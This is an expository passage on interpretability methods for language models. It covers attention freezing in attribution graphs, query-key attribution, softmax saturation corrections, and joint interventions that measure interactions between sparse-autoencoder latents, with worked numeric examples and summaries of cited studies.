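*Interactions between crosscoder features* uses these coefficients to compare the features active at two positions in an example text. One pair interacted much more strongly than any other. The paper also separates the average query and key from the parts specific to each token. Combining the average query with the specific keys identifies tokens that the head attends to more strongly whatever the current token is. Only the combination of specific queries with specific keys identifies particular pairs of tokens with strong attention between them.

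### A frozen head and an AND

Suppose a head can attend to two positions, with a score of 3 for position 1 and 0 for position 2. The score of 3 comes entirely from pairing a feature Q at the current position with a feature K at position 1. The softmax gives position 1 a weight of $e^3/(e^3+1)$, or about 0.95. A third feature, V, supplies a value of 2 at position 1, and the value at position 2 is 0, so the head contributes about 1.9.

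Removing Q makes both scores 0 and both weights 0.5, which lowers the contribution to 1.0. A graph with frozen attention keeps the weight at 0.95 and predicts no change.

| Features removed | True weight on position 1 | True contribution | Prediction with frozen attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Q | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| K | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Q and K | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
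| V | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Q and V | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The interaction term for Q and K is 0.9, so the head computes an AND of the two on top of a constant 1.0. The frozen graph gives neither an edge through this head. It captures V's effect exactly, because V acts only through the value.

Holding attention fixed can hide one input of a conjunction in an MLP. Suppose a transcoder latent at the current position reads the head's output and has a JumpReLU threshold of 1.5. With K present throughout, the latent receives 1.9 when Q and V are both present, 1.0 with V alone and 0 without V. It is active only in the first case, so it computes Q AND V. The graph for that case shows a single edge of 1.9, from V. Comparing the latent's edges with its threshold would not reveal the AND, because Q has no edge.

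If the latent also reads Q directly, the graph shows both inputs but underestimates Q's effect. If Q's direct contribution is 1, removing Q lowers the pre-activation by 1.9, but the graph accounts for only 1 of that.

The example also shows that the attention head computes part of the conjunction, so the whole conjunction can't be credited to the MLP. The latent's input already has an interaction term of 0.9 for Q and V before the threshold applies.

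### Prompts where attention is the main step

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs account for the information that moves between positions but "not why the model moved that information". They chose case studies in which attention was not the crux of the computation, and report that this omission makes the graphs "essentially useless" for many other prompts.

One such prompt is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from latents for the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it does not show why the model attended to that word. In small attention-only models, researchers had already traced this behavior to induction heads, which attend to "Sally" because the word before it matches the current word, "Aunt". The team concedes that its graphs could be considered a step backward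 here.

A multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended gives a similar result. The graph traces the answer "B" to latents on and just after the "B" in the list of options, but omits the step that identifies 1945 as correct. Even in the acronym example, the word "National" has little influence in the graph, and the researchers suspect that it mainly changes attention.

More recent work has the same restriction. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds attribution graphs for an image generator, treats attention probabilities as constants and leaves explaining them to future work. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) also freezes attention during the interventions that test its circuits. Such a test cannot detect what the graph leaves out by holding attention fixed. In the example above, removing Q with attention frozen would leave the contribution at 1.9, and the graph would appear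 to be correct.

Freezing attention matters less when a change barely moves a head's scores. Small attention weights are especially hard to change. Raising one from 0.01 to 0.5 takes a score increase of about 4.6.

In other experiments, attention accounts for much of the measured effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, trained one direction in the residual stream so that copying it from another prompt would make that prompt's answer more likely. At most places in the network, copying only this direction changed the output more than copying the whole state. Most of the excess came through changes in attention weights, so an analysis that freezes attention would miss it.

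### Query-key attribution

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) extends attribution graphs to explain attention scores. The researchers train an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and write each score as an exact sum of products of a query-side latent and a key-side latent, plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. They then rank the terms by size.

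They also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge, to find which scores to examine. This is impractical with transcoder latents several layers apart, because the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Using SAEs at every layer limits each edge to a single attention layer. But edges through MLPs, which are linear with transcoders, are then nonlinear and may hold only near the prompt in question. The method explains conjunctions in attention better but brings back the problems of using slopes to explain conjunctions in MLPs.

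One of the team's cases closely resembles the example of Q and V. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. A latent for plausible properties is active when the color is yellow, and a latent for discordant statements is active when it is red. Both latents receive strong input from latents on the word "banana", but those inputs don't explain why the model treats the two colors differently.

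The difference lies in which heads carry the input. A yellow latent on the query side and a banana latent on the key side together raise the attention scores of one group of heads, called concordance heads, and lower those of another, called discordance heads. A red latent paired with the banana latent does the reverse. Reducing a yellow latent and adding a red one on the query side of these heads shifted their attention and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". This confirms that the color affects the answer through attention, a route that a graph with fixed attention omits.

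In the Aunt Sally prompt, the relevant heads attend more to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. The researchers removed the key-side latents for an aunt's or uncle's name from these heads' attention scores but left the values unchanged. The model then predicted generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally". The researchers had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the other heads' attention patterns. They suspect that later heads compensate when their patterns aren't frozen, which would make the heads partly redundant.

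A score can also contain several conjunctions. When the aunt is "Mary Sue" and the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", query-side "Mary" latents interact with key-side latents for the token after "Mary". Latents for the name of an aunt or uncle also interact across the two positions. The cross terms between these two kinds are weak, so the score contains at least two separate products. Kamath and colleagues stress that even this is a great simplification, because several other interactions contribute independently, including a query-side bias that favors names in general.

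For the multiple-choice question, the heads respond to "correct answer" latents on the key side, and moving these latents to another option changes the model's choice. How the model computes these latents is less clear. They seem to combine latents for 1945 with latents for the end of World War II, possibly as another conjunction, but error nodes obscure the inputs from other tokens.

Kamath and colleagues explain attention scores but not the weights computed from them. Adding 3 to every score changes none of the weights, so even a large term has no effect if it is the same at every position. A term's effect also depends on the rest of the score. In the two-position example, raising the first score from 0 to 3 adds 0.45 to its weight, but raising it from 3 to 6 adds only 0.045. The researchers can inspect the scores at competing positions by hand, but they have no automatic way to find the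 ones that matter.

The number of terms is also a difficulty, since one head's score contains 40,000 products if 200 latents are active at each of two positions. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a model to use sparser attention, which leaves fewer positions to consider. Across ten attribution graphs, accounting for 90% of the attribution took 16.1 times fewer query-key position pairs in the sparse model than in ordinary GPT-2.

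Bushnaq and colleagues decompose the attention layer itself, writing attention scores as sums over pairs of weight-matrix subcomponents, many of which span several heads. In their four-layer model, a query subcomponent active on some forms of "to be" interacts with a key subcomponent to detect "it" followed by such a verb. A latent that responds to "is" after "it" could therefore reflect a conjunction computed by attention rather than by an MLP.

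*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces attention layers with many sparse heads. Combined with transcoders, these heads gave a clear graph of induction in a two-layer model. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs with such attention nodes for the larger Qwen3-1.7B.

### Recomputing the softmax

Letting derivatives pass through attention weights does not fully solve the problem, because the softmax is nearly flat when one weight is close to 1. The slope of a weight $A$ with respect to its own score is $A(1-A)$. In the two-position example, the slope of the head's contribution is $2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05$, or about 0.09. Removing Q lowers the score by 3, so the predicted drop in the contribution is 0.27, but the true drop is 0.9. If the original score were 8 and removing Q lowered it by 8, the predicted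 drop would be 0.005 and the true drop 1.0.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, correct attribution patching for this error. When they replace a query or key with its value from another prompt, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use slopes only for what comes afterward. If $A_k$ are the original weights, $A'_k$ are the recomputed weights and $m$ is the quantity to explain, the estimated effect of replacing one query is

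$$\sum_k (A'_k - A_k)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial A_k}$$

In the example, $m$ is the head's contribution, and its slopes with respect to the two weights are 2 and 0. The estimated change is $(0.5 - 0.95)\times 2 = -0.9$, which matches the true change. Computing the correction for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two ordinary runs of the model.

On a prompt about cities and countries, ordinary attribution patching ranked many queries and keys in Pythia-12B low even though their measured effects were large. Replacing many of them changed the attention weights substantially, as expected if saturation caused the errors. The correction removed most of these errors. Kramár and colleagues use the estimates to choose which components to test with real interventions, so missing an important component is worse than including an unimportant one.

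The corrected method still uses a linear approximation for everything after the recomputed weights, including MLP conjunctions. Suppose a neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(h - 1.5)$, where $h$ is the head's contribution. When $h$ falls from 1.9 to 1.0, the method predicts that the neuron's output drops by 0.9, but it drops by only 0.4, to zero. If the effect then passes through the query or key of a later head, the method uses the slope of that head's softmax, which may be saturated too.

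Li applied the same idea to SAE latents. The method recomputed attention after each intervention, used slopes for the rest of the layer and then reselected the active latents. On the SAEs trained for the study, the median error was 0.013, compared with 0.017 for the margin graph, which also used slopes for attention. Saturation therefore caused little of the error in that setting. But Li measured effects only one layer later, so the result is weak evidence about long chains of attention heads.

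Recomputing one score at a time also misses redundancy. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen et al., 2025) gives the example of a head with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0. The first two scores act like inputs to an OR gate. Suppressing either one moves its weight to the other, so the output stays at 1. Suppressing both moves the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

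The slope is close to zero here for a different reason than saturation. If $g_k$ is the slope of the output with respect to weight $k$, the slope with respect to score $j$ is

$$A_j \sum_{k \neq j} A_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

The first two positions have equal $g$, so the difference between them is zero, and the third position has almost no weight. Recomputing exactly with only one of the scores suppressed would also give zero. That is the correct effect of suppressing that score, but it does not show that the pair matters.

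Edin and colleagues respond by flattening the softmax when they compute derivatives. This gives more weight to positions with different values, so the differences no longer cancel. Combined with two other changes to the derivatives, this method achieved the best results on a standard benchmark for finding circuits. The method's scores are meant to approximate the effect of suppressing several attention scores together, so suppressing one attention score at a time cannot test them.

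## What changing several features at once reveals

As with attention scores, changing features one at a time can miss that two of them work together or that either can replace the other. Joint interventions change both features in the same forward pass. They take many runs, but they measure the model's response directly instead of extrapolating from slopes.

### Four runs for one pair of latents

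Take two latents, A and B, from the same SAE, with activations $z_A$ and $z_B$ and directions $d_A$ and $d_B$. To remove A, a researcher subtracts its contribution $z_A d_A$ from the activation vector $h$ and runs the rest of the model. If $m$ is the quantity to explain, the interaction term is

$$I = m(h) - m(h - z_A d_A) - m(h - z_B d_B) + m(h - z_A d_A - z_B d_B)$$

The four vectors form the corners of a parallelogram, so any linear function of $h$ gives $I = 0$. A nonzero $I$ must come from a nonlinear step after the edit.

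All four runs have to treat the SAE's reconstruction error the same way. Suppose that replacing $h$ with its reconstruction lowers $m$ by 0.5. Comparing the untouched model with three edited reconstructions would then give $I = +0.5$ for two latents whose effects simply add. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* by using the reconstruction as the baseline for every removal. Subtracting contributions from the original vector also works, because it leaves the error in place in every run.

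When latents are in different layers, a chain can look like an AND. Suppose latent A activates latent B in a later layer, and only B affects the output. The output is 1 when both are active. Removing A also switches B off, so removing A, B or both gives an output of 0, and $I$ is 1. But A acts only through B, so the model has not combined them. If the researcher holds B at its original value while removing A, the output stays at 1 and $I$ falls to 0.

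Four runs also test only one prompt. Hoang and colleagues removed the same latent in many contexts and recorded how all the model's logits changed. They used SAEs with about 65,000 latents on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. If the later layers were a fixed linear map, removing a given latent would always shift the logits in the same direction, and only the size of the shift would vary. Few latents behaved this way. Latents for facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects confined to a few directions. The effects of latents involved in copying words or applying rules from the prompt were mostly scattered.

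That scatter makes sense for a latent that helps the model copy a word from the prompt, because the latent's effect on the output depends on the word. The result is evidence that latents interact with their context, but identifying the features they interact with requires a second intervention.

### Finding the step that combines two features

To test whether one MLP layer combines the features, a researcher can edit the stream just before that layer and read a single neuron. If the scaling of the stream is held fixed, the neuron's pre-activation is linear in the stream, so its interaction term is zero. Any interaction in the neuron's output then comes from the neuron's nonlinearity. If the conjunction is spread across many neurons, the researcher can instead read a latent of an SAE trained on the layer's output. Reading the latent's pre-activation is safer, because the latent's threshold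 could add an interaction.

If the features enter the computation earlier, attention may combine them before they reach the MLP. Running the four conditions once with attention free and once with it frozen helps separate attention's effect from the MLP's. For example, the head from the previous section contributes 1.9 when features Q and V are both present, 1.0 with V alone and 0 without V. An MLP neuron could add this contribution to a direct input of 1 from Q, then subtract 2 and apply a ReLU.

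| Interaction term of Q and V | Attention free | Attention frozen |
|---|---|---|
| At the neuron's pre-activation | 0.9 | 0 |
| At the neuron's output | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Attention and the neuron can each compute the AND on their own, so dividing the 0.9 between them would be arbitrary. In the first column, the interaction is already complete when it reaches the neuron, so from that column alone we would credit attention with all of it. The second column shows that the neuron would have computed the same AND if attention had not.

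### Sampling subsets of sixteen latents

Sixteen latents form 120 pairs. A researcher could measure all 120 interaction terms with 137 runs: one with nothing removed, 16 with one latent removed and 120 with two removed. But each term would describe the interaction only when the other 14 latents are present. Testing every combination takes $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ runs per prompt, and each additional latent doubles that number.

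In their study of October 2026, Ma and colleagues ran 384 randomly chosen subsets per prompt instead. For each prompt they took the 16 most strongly active latents at one layer and token position. Each subset $S$ kept each latent with probability one half, and they subtracted the contributions of the others from the activation vector. They then fitted the measured response $g(S)$ with single and pairwise terms:

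$$g(S) \approx \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i + \sum_{i<j;\; i,j \in S} \theta_{ij}$$

If no combinations larger than pairs matter, $\theta_i$ is the effect of adding latent $i$ when the other 15 are absent, and $\theta_{ij}$ is the interaction term of latents $i$ and $j$. The model with only single effects has 17 coefficients, and the pairwise model has 137. The researchers fitted both on 256 subsets and tested them on the other 128.

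Sampling needs far fewer runs than testing every subset because each run gives information about all the pairs. The main comparison covered 18 combinations of model and behavior, with 1,000 prompts each. It took about 7 million runs, whereas testing every subset would have taken 1.2 billion.

### How well single effects predict joint effects

The main measure in the study is the share of variation across subsets that the best sum of single effects fails to explain:

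$$R_1 = \frac{\min_a\, \mathbb{E}_S\big[(g(S) - a(S))^2\big]}{\text{Var}_S[g(S)]}, \qquad a(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$$

Ma and colleagues call this the SAE additivity residual. It is 0 if the effects of the 16 latents add, and 1 if their individual effects explain nothing. The corresponding residual $R_2$ also allows pairwise terms. As a check, they replaced the rest of the model with a linear function, and the residual was zero up to rounding error.

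They tested Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using SAEs roughly two thirds to three quarters of the way through each model. The output was usually the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer. These are the median residuals:

| Behavior | Gemma 3 4B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated name | 0.037 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.031 |
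| Choosing a gendered pronoun | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.082 |
| Recalling a fact | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.077 |
| Identifying the indirect object | 0.042 | 0.015 | 0.042 |
| Comparing two numbers | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.056 |

Single effects therefore explained between 92% and 98% of the variation. Factual recall had a higher residual than copying and agreement in all three models, but the order of the other behaviors varied from model to model.

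Pairwise terms improved predictions in all 18 settings. The average rank correlation between predicted and measured responses rose from 0.9782 to 0.9959. Ma and colleagues also used each model to pick the subset with the highest predicted response from those it had not been fitted on. The chosen subset's measured response fell short of the highest by an average of 2.7% of the full range of responses with single effects, and by 0.5% with pairs.

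A model with 120 extra coefficients might predict better just because it is more flexible. To check this, the researchers replaced the 120 pairwise terms with 120 randomly chosen three-way terms. These models did worse than the pairwise model in every setting, so the improvement comes from pairs.

The share of the residual that pairs account for is harder to estimate. The estimates were 76% to 83% for Mistral on copying, factual recall and indirect objects, but only 28% for Gemma on number comparison. Fitting 137 coefficients to 256 subsets leaves considerable fitting error, which makes pairs look less important than they are, so Ma and colleagues do not treat the fitted $R_2$ as a precise estimate.

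### Rotated coordinates and depth

The residual depends on which directions a researcher removes. Ma and colleagues rotated the 16 contributions into 16 mixtures that spanned the same space and had the same sum, then repeated the experiment. The SAE latents had a lower median residual than the mixtures in all 18 settings. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral, the medians were 0.0218 for the latents and 0.1196 for the mixtures. For number comparison in the same model, they were nearly equal, at 0.0646 for the latents and 0.0656 for the mixtures.

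This suggests that the effects of SAE latents are closer to additive than those of arbitrary mixtures, but the gap has another possible explanation. The experiment either keeps a latent or removes it, so it tests only two strengths. Two points cannot show whether the output curves as a latent grows, so any curvature is counted as part of that latent's additive effect. A rotation spreads the latent over several mixtures, and the same curvature then appears as interaction between them. Part of the gap could therefore come from a few strong latents with curved effects.

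Residuals were usually larger in earlier layers. The median fell between the earliest and latest sampled layers in eight of nine comparisons. For factual recall in Mistral, it fell from 0.266 at layer 8 to 0.055 at layer 24. The exception was copying in Llama, where the median rose from 0.200 to 0.256.

Residuals may be lower at later layers because an edit there passes through fewer nonlinear steps before it reaches the output. The rotated mixtures support this, since their residuals also fell in eight of the nine comparisons. A late SAE may also already have latents for conjunctions that earlier layers computed. Removing such a latent is a single effect, even if two features produced it. Residuals can therefore be low late in a model even if earlier layers compute many conjunctions.

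### Why a small residual can hide an AND

Like the squared scores of Tsang and colleagues, the residual ignores the sign of an interaction, so it cannot tell an AND from an OR. With independent sampling at probability one half, the part that pairs account for is

$$R_1 - R_2 = \frac{1}{16\,\text{Var}_S[g(S)]} \sum_{i<j} \bar{I}_{ij}^{\,2}$$

where $\bar{I}_{ij}$ is the interaction term for latents $i$ and $j$, averaged over which of the other latents are present. Applying the formula to two latents and the familiar gates gives:

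| Gate | $I$ | Variance of the output | $R_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADDER | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| AND | +1 | 3/16 | 1/3 |
| OR | −1 | 3/16 | 1/3 |
| XOR | −2 | 1/4 | 1 |

When two latents are each present half the time, their interaction accounts for only one third of the variation in a perfect AND, because their individual effects can explain the other two thirds.

Latents that act additively lower the residual further. Suppose 14 of the 16 latents each add 1 to the output and the remaining two form a perfect AND that also adds 1. The residual is then $0.0625/3.6875$, or 0.017. With three such ANDs and ten additive latents, it is 0.061. The medians in the table of behaviors run from 0.015 to 0.082, which is consistent with one or more perfect ANDs among the 16 latents, but equally consistent with redundant latents or with weak curvature spread over all the pairs.

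The residual also reflects every step between the edit and the logits, so it cannot place an interaction in a particular MLP.

Reporting the coefficients of the fitted pairwise model would distinguish an AND from an OR, which the residual alone does not. An AND would have a large $\theta_{ij}$ with $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$ near zero, while an OR would have large $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$ and a $\theta_{ij}$ of the opposite sign. To find where the features are combined, a researcher could repeat the sampling, measuring the neurons of the next MLP layer instead.

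An SAE can reconstruct activations well even when the joint effects of its latents are hard to predict. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at one layer of Gemma 3 1B and counted how often adding up the effects of changing single latents gave the wrong direction for the effect of changing them together. These errors were more common on prompts with a higher $R_1$, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.43. Their correlation with the SAE's reconstruction error on a prompt was close to zero or slightly negative.

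### Adding directions instead of removing them

Single effects were much less useful when Ma and colleagues added directions to the model. They took 16 SAE directions and their strengths from CorrSteer, a published steering method. Each direction was for a different layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They tried 1,024 subsets of these directions and measured accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

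| Model of the joint effect | Residual | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Single effects | 0.6424 | 0.5874 |
| Single and pairwise effects | 0.3891 | 0.7790 |

Single effects explained only about 36% of the variation in accuracy, and adding pairwise effects raised this to 61%. A researcher who picked the best directions one at a time could therefore easily end up with a poor combination.

Much of the contrast with the removal experiments may come from differences in design. Removing an active latent lowers it to zero, a value it often has on other text, whereas steering can add a direction that the prompt did not activate. The steering edits were also spread over layers 12 to 30, so earlier edits changed the activations that later ones were added to. Finally, the outcome was accuracy, whose cutoff can make additive changes in logits look like interactions.

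Chance also matters more here, because a few questions can decide how two subsets rank. The researchers fitted the models separately for 14 subjects with 100 questions each. Pairwise terms raised the rank correlation from 0.32 to 0.71 in chemistry but lowered it in four subjects, including law, where it fell from 0.51 to 0.42. The overall gain from pairwise terms is large enough to take seriously, but a residual of 0.64 in accuracy is not directly comparable to a residual of 0.05 in logits.

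The steering residual also grows with the number of directions. In a smaller sample of subsets, it rose from 0.26 for six directions to 0.79 for 20. The residual increased less when latents were removed from Gemma 3 1B on number comparison, from 0.046 for six latents to 0.087 for 20.

### Suppressing three latents together

A joint edit is usually larger than each of the single edits that make it up. Two perpendicular edits of length 1 add up to an edit of length 1.41, and three add up to 1.73. A joint edit may therefore do more damage just because it is larger.

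Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, include a control for this. They worked with three latents in Qwen3 1.7B, labeled philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimer, and wonder at the cosmos. Subtracting any one of the three directions with a strength of 500 left practical answers, such as a recipe for tomato soup, intact. Subtracting all three at that strength produced text that still had the layout of a recipe but with meaningless codes in place of the content. The three directions overlap a little, so the joint edit had a length of about 955. The researchers compared it with other edits of similar length and counted the outputs that contained such codes:

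| Edit | Outputs with codes |
|---|---|
| The three latents together | 7 of 72 |
| Philosophy latent alone, at strength 1,000 | 1 of 90 |
| Random directions, at strength 1,000 | 6 of 2,400 |
| Five other sets of three latents | 0 of 360 |

The codes clearly depend on these specific directions, not just on size. The comparison with the single latent is less certain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. The other sets of three latents also did damage. With one set, 54% of outputs were degenerate, for example repeating a word over and over, but none contained codes.

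In Llama 3.1 8B, the size of the edit explained more of the effect. Subtracting three latents at strength 10 ruined 20.8% of practical answers, while subtracting only one of them at the same strength ruined none. When the researchers increased the single edit to the length of the joint one, it ruined 12.5%, and the confidence intervals overlapped heavily.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the three Qwen latents are individually substitutable but jointly necessary for meaningful content. In terms of gates, this redundancy would be an OR. But the experiment did not exactly remove the latents. The researchers chose latents that were much more active on introspective questions than on practical requests. When the model is writing a recipe, subtracting 500 units along such a latent's direction mostly pushes the activation past the point where the feature is absent, into a range that may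 have no meaning for the model. The resulting damage shows how the model responds to that push, but it is weak evidence about what the latents do when the model writes a recipe normally.

### Joint edits in an image generator

*DifFRACT* contains two small experiments in which neither of two edits works alone. The first prompts FLUX.1 [schnell], an image generator, for a dog. In the attribution graph, one latent, active on the word "dog", appeared to suppress cat features. Inverting that latent alone produced no cats, and suppressing the dog latents alone produced a cat in 1 of 36 images. Doing both produced a cat in 36.1% of images.

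If the unedited prompts produce no cats, the interaction is about 33 percentage points. However, the single edits multiplied activations by −60, while the joint edit used −20 for the dog latents and −30 for the suppressor, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the suppressor, as the paper acknowledges. Whether an image contains a cat is also a yes-or-no outcome, so it has the same weakness as accuracy.

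The second experiment used the prompt "a red apple on a wooden table" and the same strength throughout. Suppressing the red latents mostly gave a green apple, and amplifying the blue latents had no visible effect. Only making both edits together gave a blue apple, and it did so on three of five random seeds. This is close to a complete two-by-two design, but with one prompt and five seeds it is only an illustration.

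The same paper tests attribution graphs more systematically, but only with single edits. For each of 86 graphs, the researchers removed the 30 most influential latents from the original model one at a time and measured how the other 29 changed. The rank correlation between predicted and measured changes averaged 0.68 for graphs that explain an image latent and 0.55 for those that explain a text latent. Like the similar check by Ameisen and colleagues, this did not test the removal of pairs. It also did not test the sign of an effect, because it compared absolute values.

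Agreement between attribution methods cannot replace such tests. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used three methods to score 116 SAE latents in GPT-2 small for their role in classifying the sentiment of film reviews. The methods' scores had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but at most 0.28 with the measured size of each latent's effect on the model. Part of this gap is unsurprising. The methods explained a separate classifier trained on the latents, while the effects were measured on the language model's own output, so the methods could agree about the classifier and still be wrong about the model.

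### Edits outside the model's normal range

The main objection to joint interventions is that they create activations the model never produces on real text. Ma and colleagues' study removed, on average, half of the 16 strongest latents at once. Some latents may always occur together, so removing only one produces a combination that no prompt would. The model was not trained to handle such combinations, and an interaction measured there may play no part in its ordinary behavior. Backup heads are a related problem, since they take over only after a researcher has disabled the main head.

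One response is to make milder edits. In nine settings, Ma and colleagues kept each latent with probability 0.75 instead of 0.5, so subsets lost four latents on average instead of eight. Pairwise terms still improved the rank correlation in all nine. In a separate test, they subtracted only half of each removed contribution, and $R_1$ fell in eight of the nine settings.

The second result is hard to interpret because the residual would shrink under milder edits both if the model computes genuine ANDs and if the larger edits had taken it out of its normal range. A milder edit can hide a real conjunction, as it did for the thresholded sum when the inputs fell only from 1 to 0.6.

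Matched controls are more informative. A researcher can repeat the four runs with random directions of the same length and with unrelated latents that are about equally active on the prompt. If the pair of interest interacts far more strongly than the controls, a general reaction to large edits is an unlikely explanation. But random directions reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third in Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's matched comparison, so the baseline interaction to subtract may be well above zero.

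Edits can isolate a feature but may push activations outside their normal range. Natural prompts avoid this problem when they supply all four combinations of two features, as the sums 36+59, 36+51, 32+59 and 32+51 do for the last digits 6 and 9. However, changing the prompt changes several things at once.

A researcher can also combine the two methods by replacing a latent's activation with its value on a matching prompt that lacks the feature, instead of setting it to zero. For the sum 36+59, the latent for a final 6 would take its value from 32+59, and the latent for a final 9 from 36+51. Each edited run then has a natural counterpart with the same combination of digits. If a downstream neuron has similar activations in both runs, the edit has probably stayed within the normal range, and the interaction term measured from the edits should match the one measured from the prompts.

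This check works only for features that sometimes occur separately. If two features always occur together, no natural prompt shows what one does without the other, so the interaction term can be estimated only from edits that put the model in states that did not arise in training.
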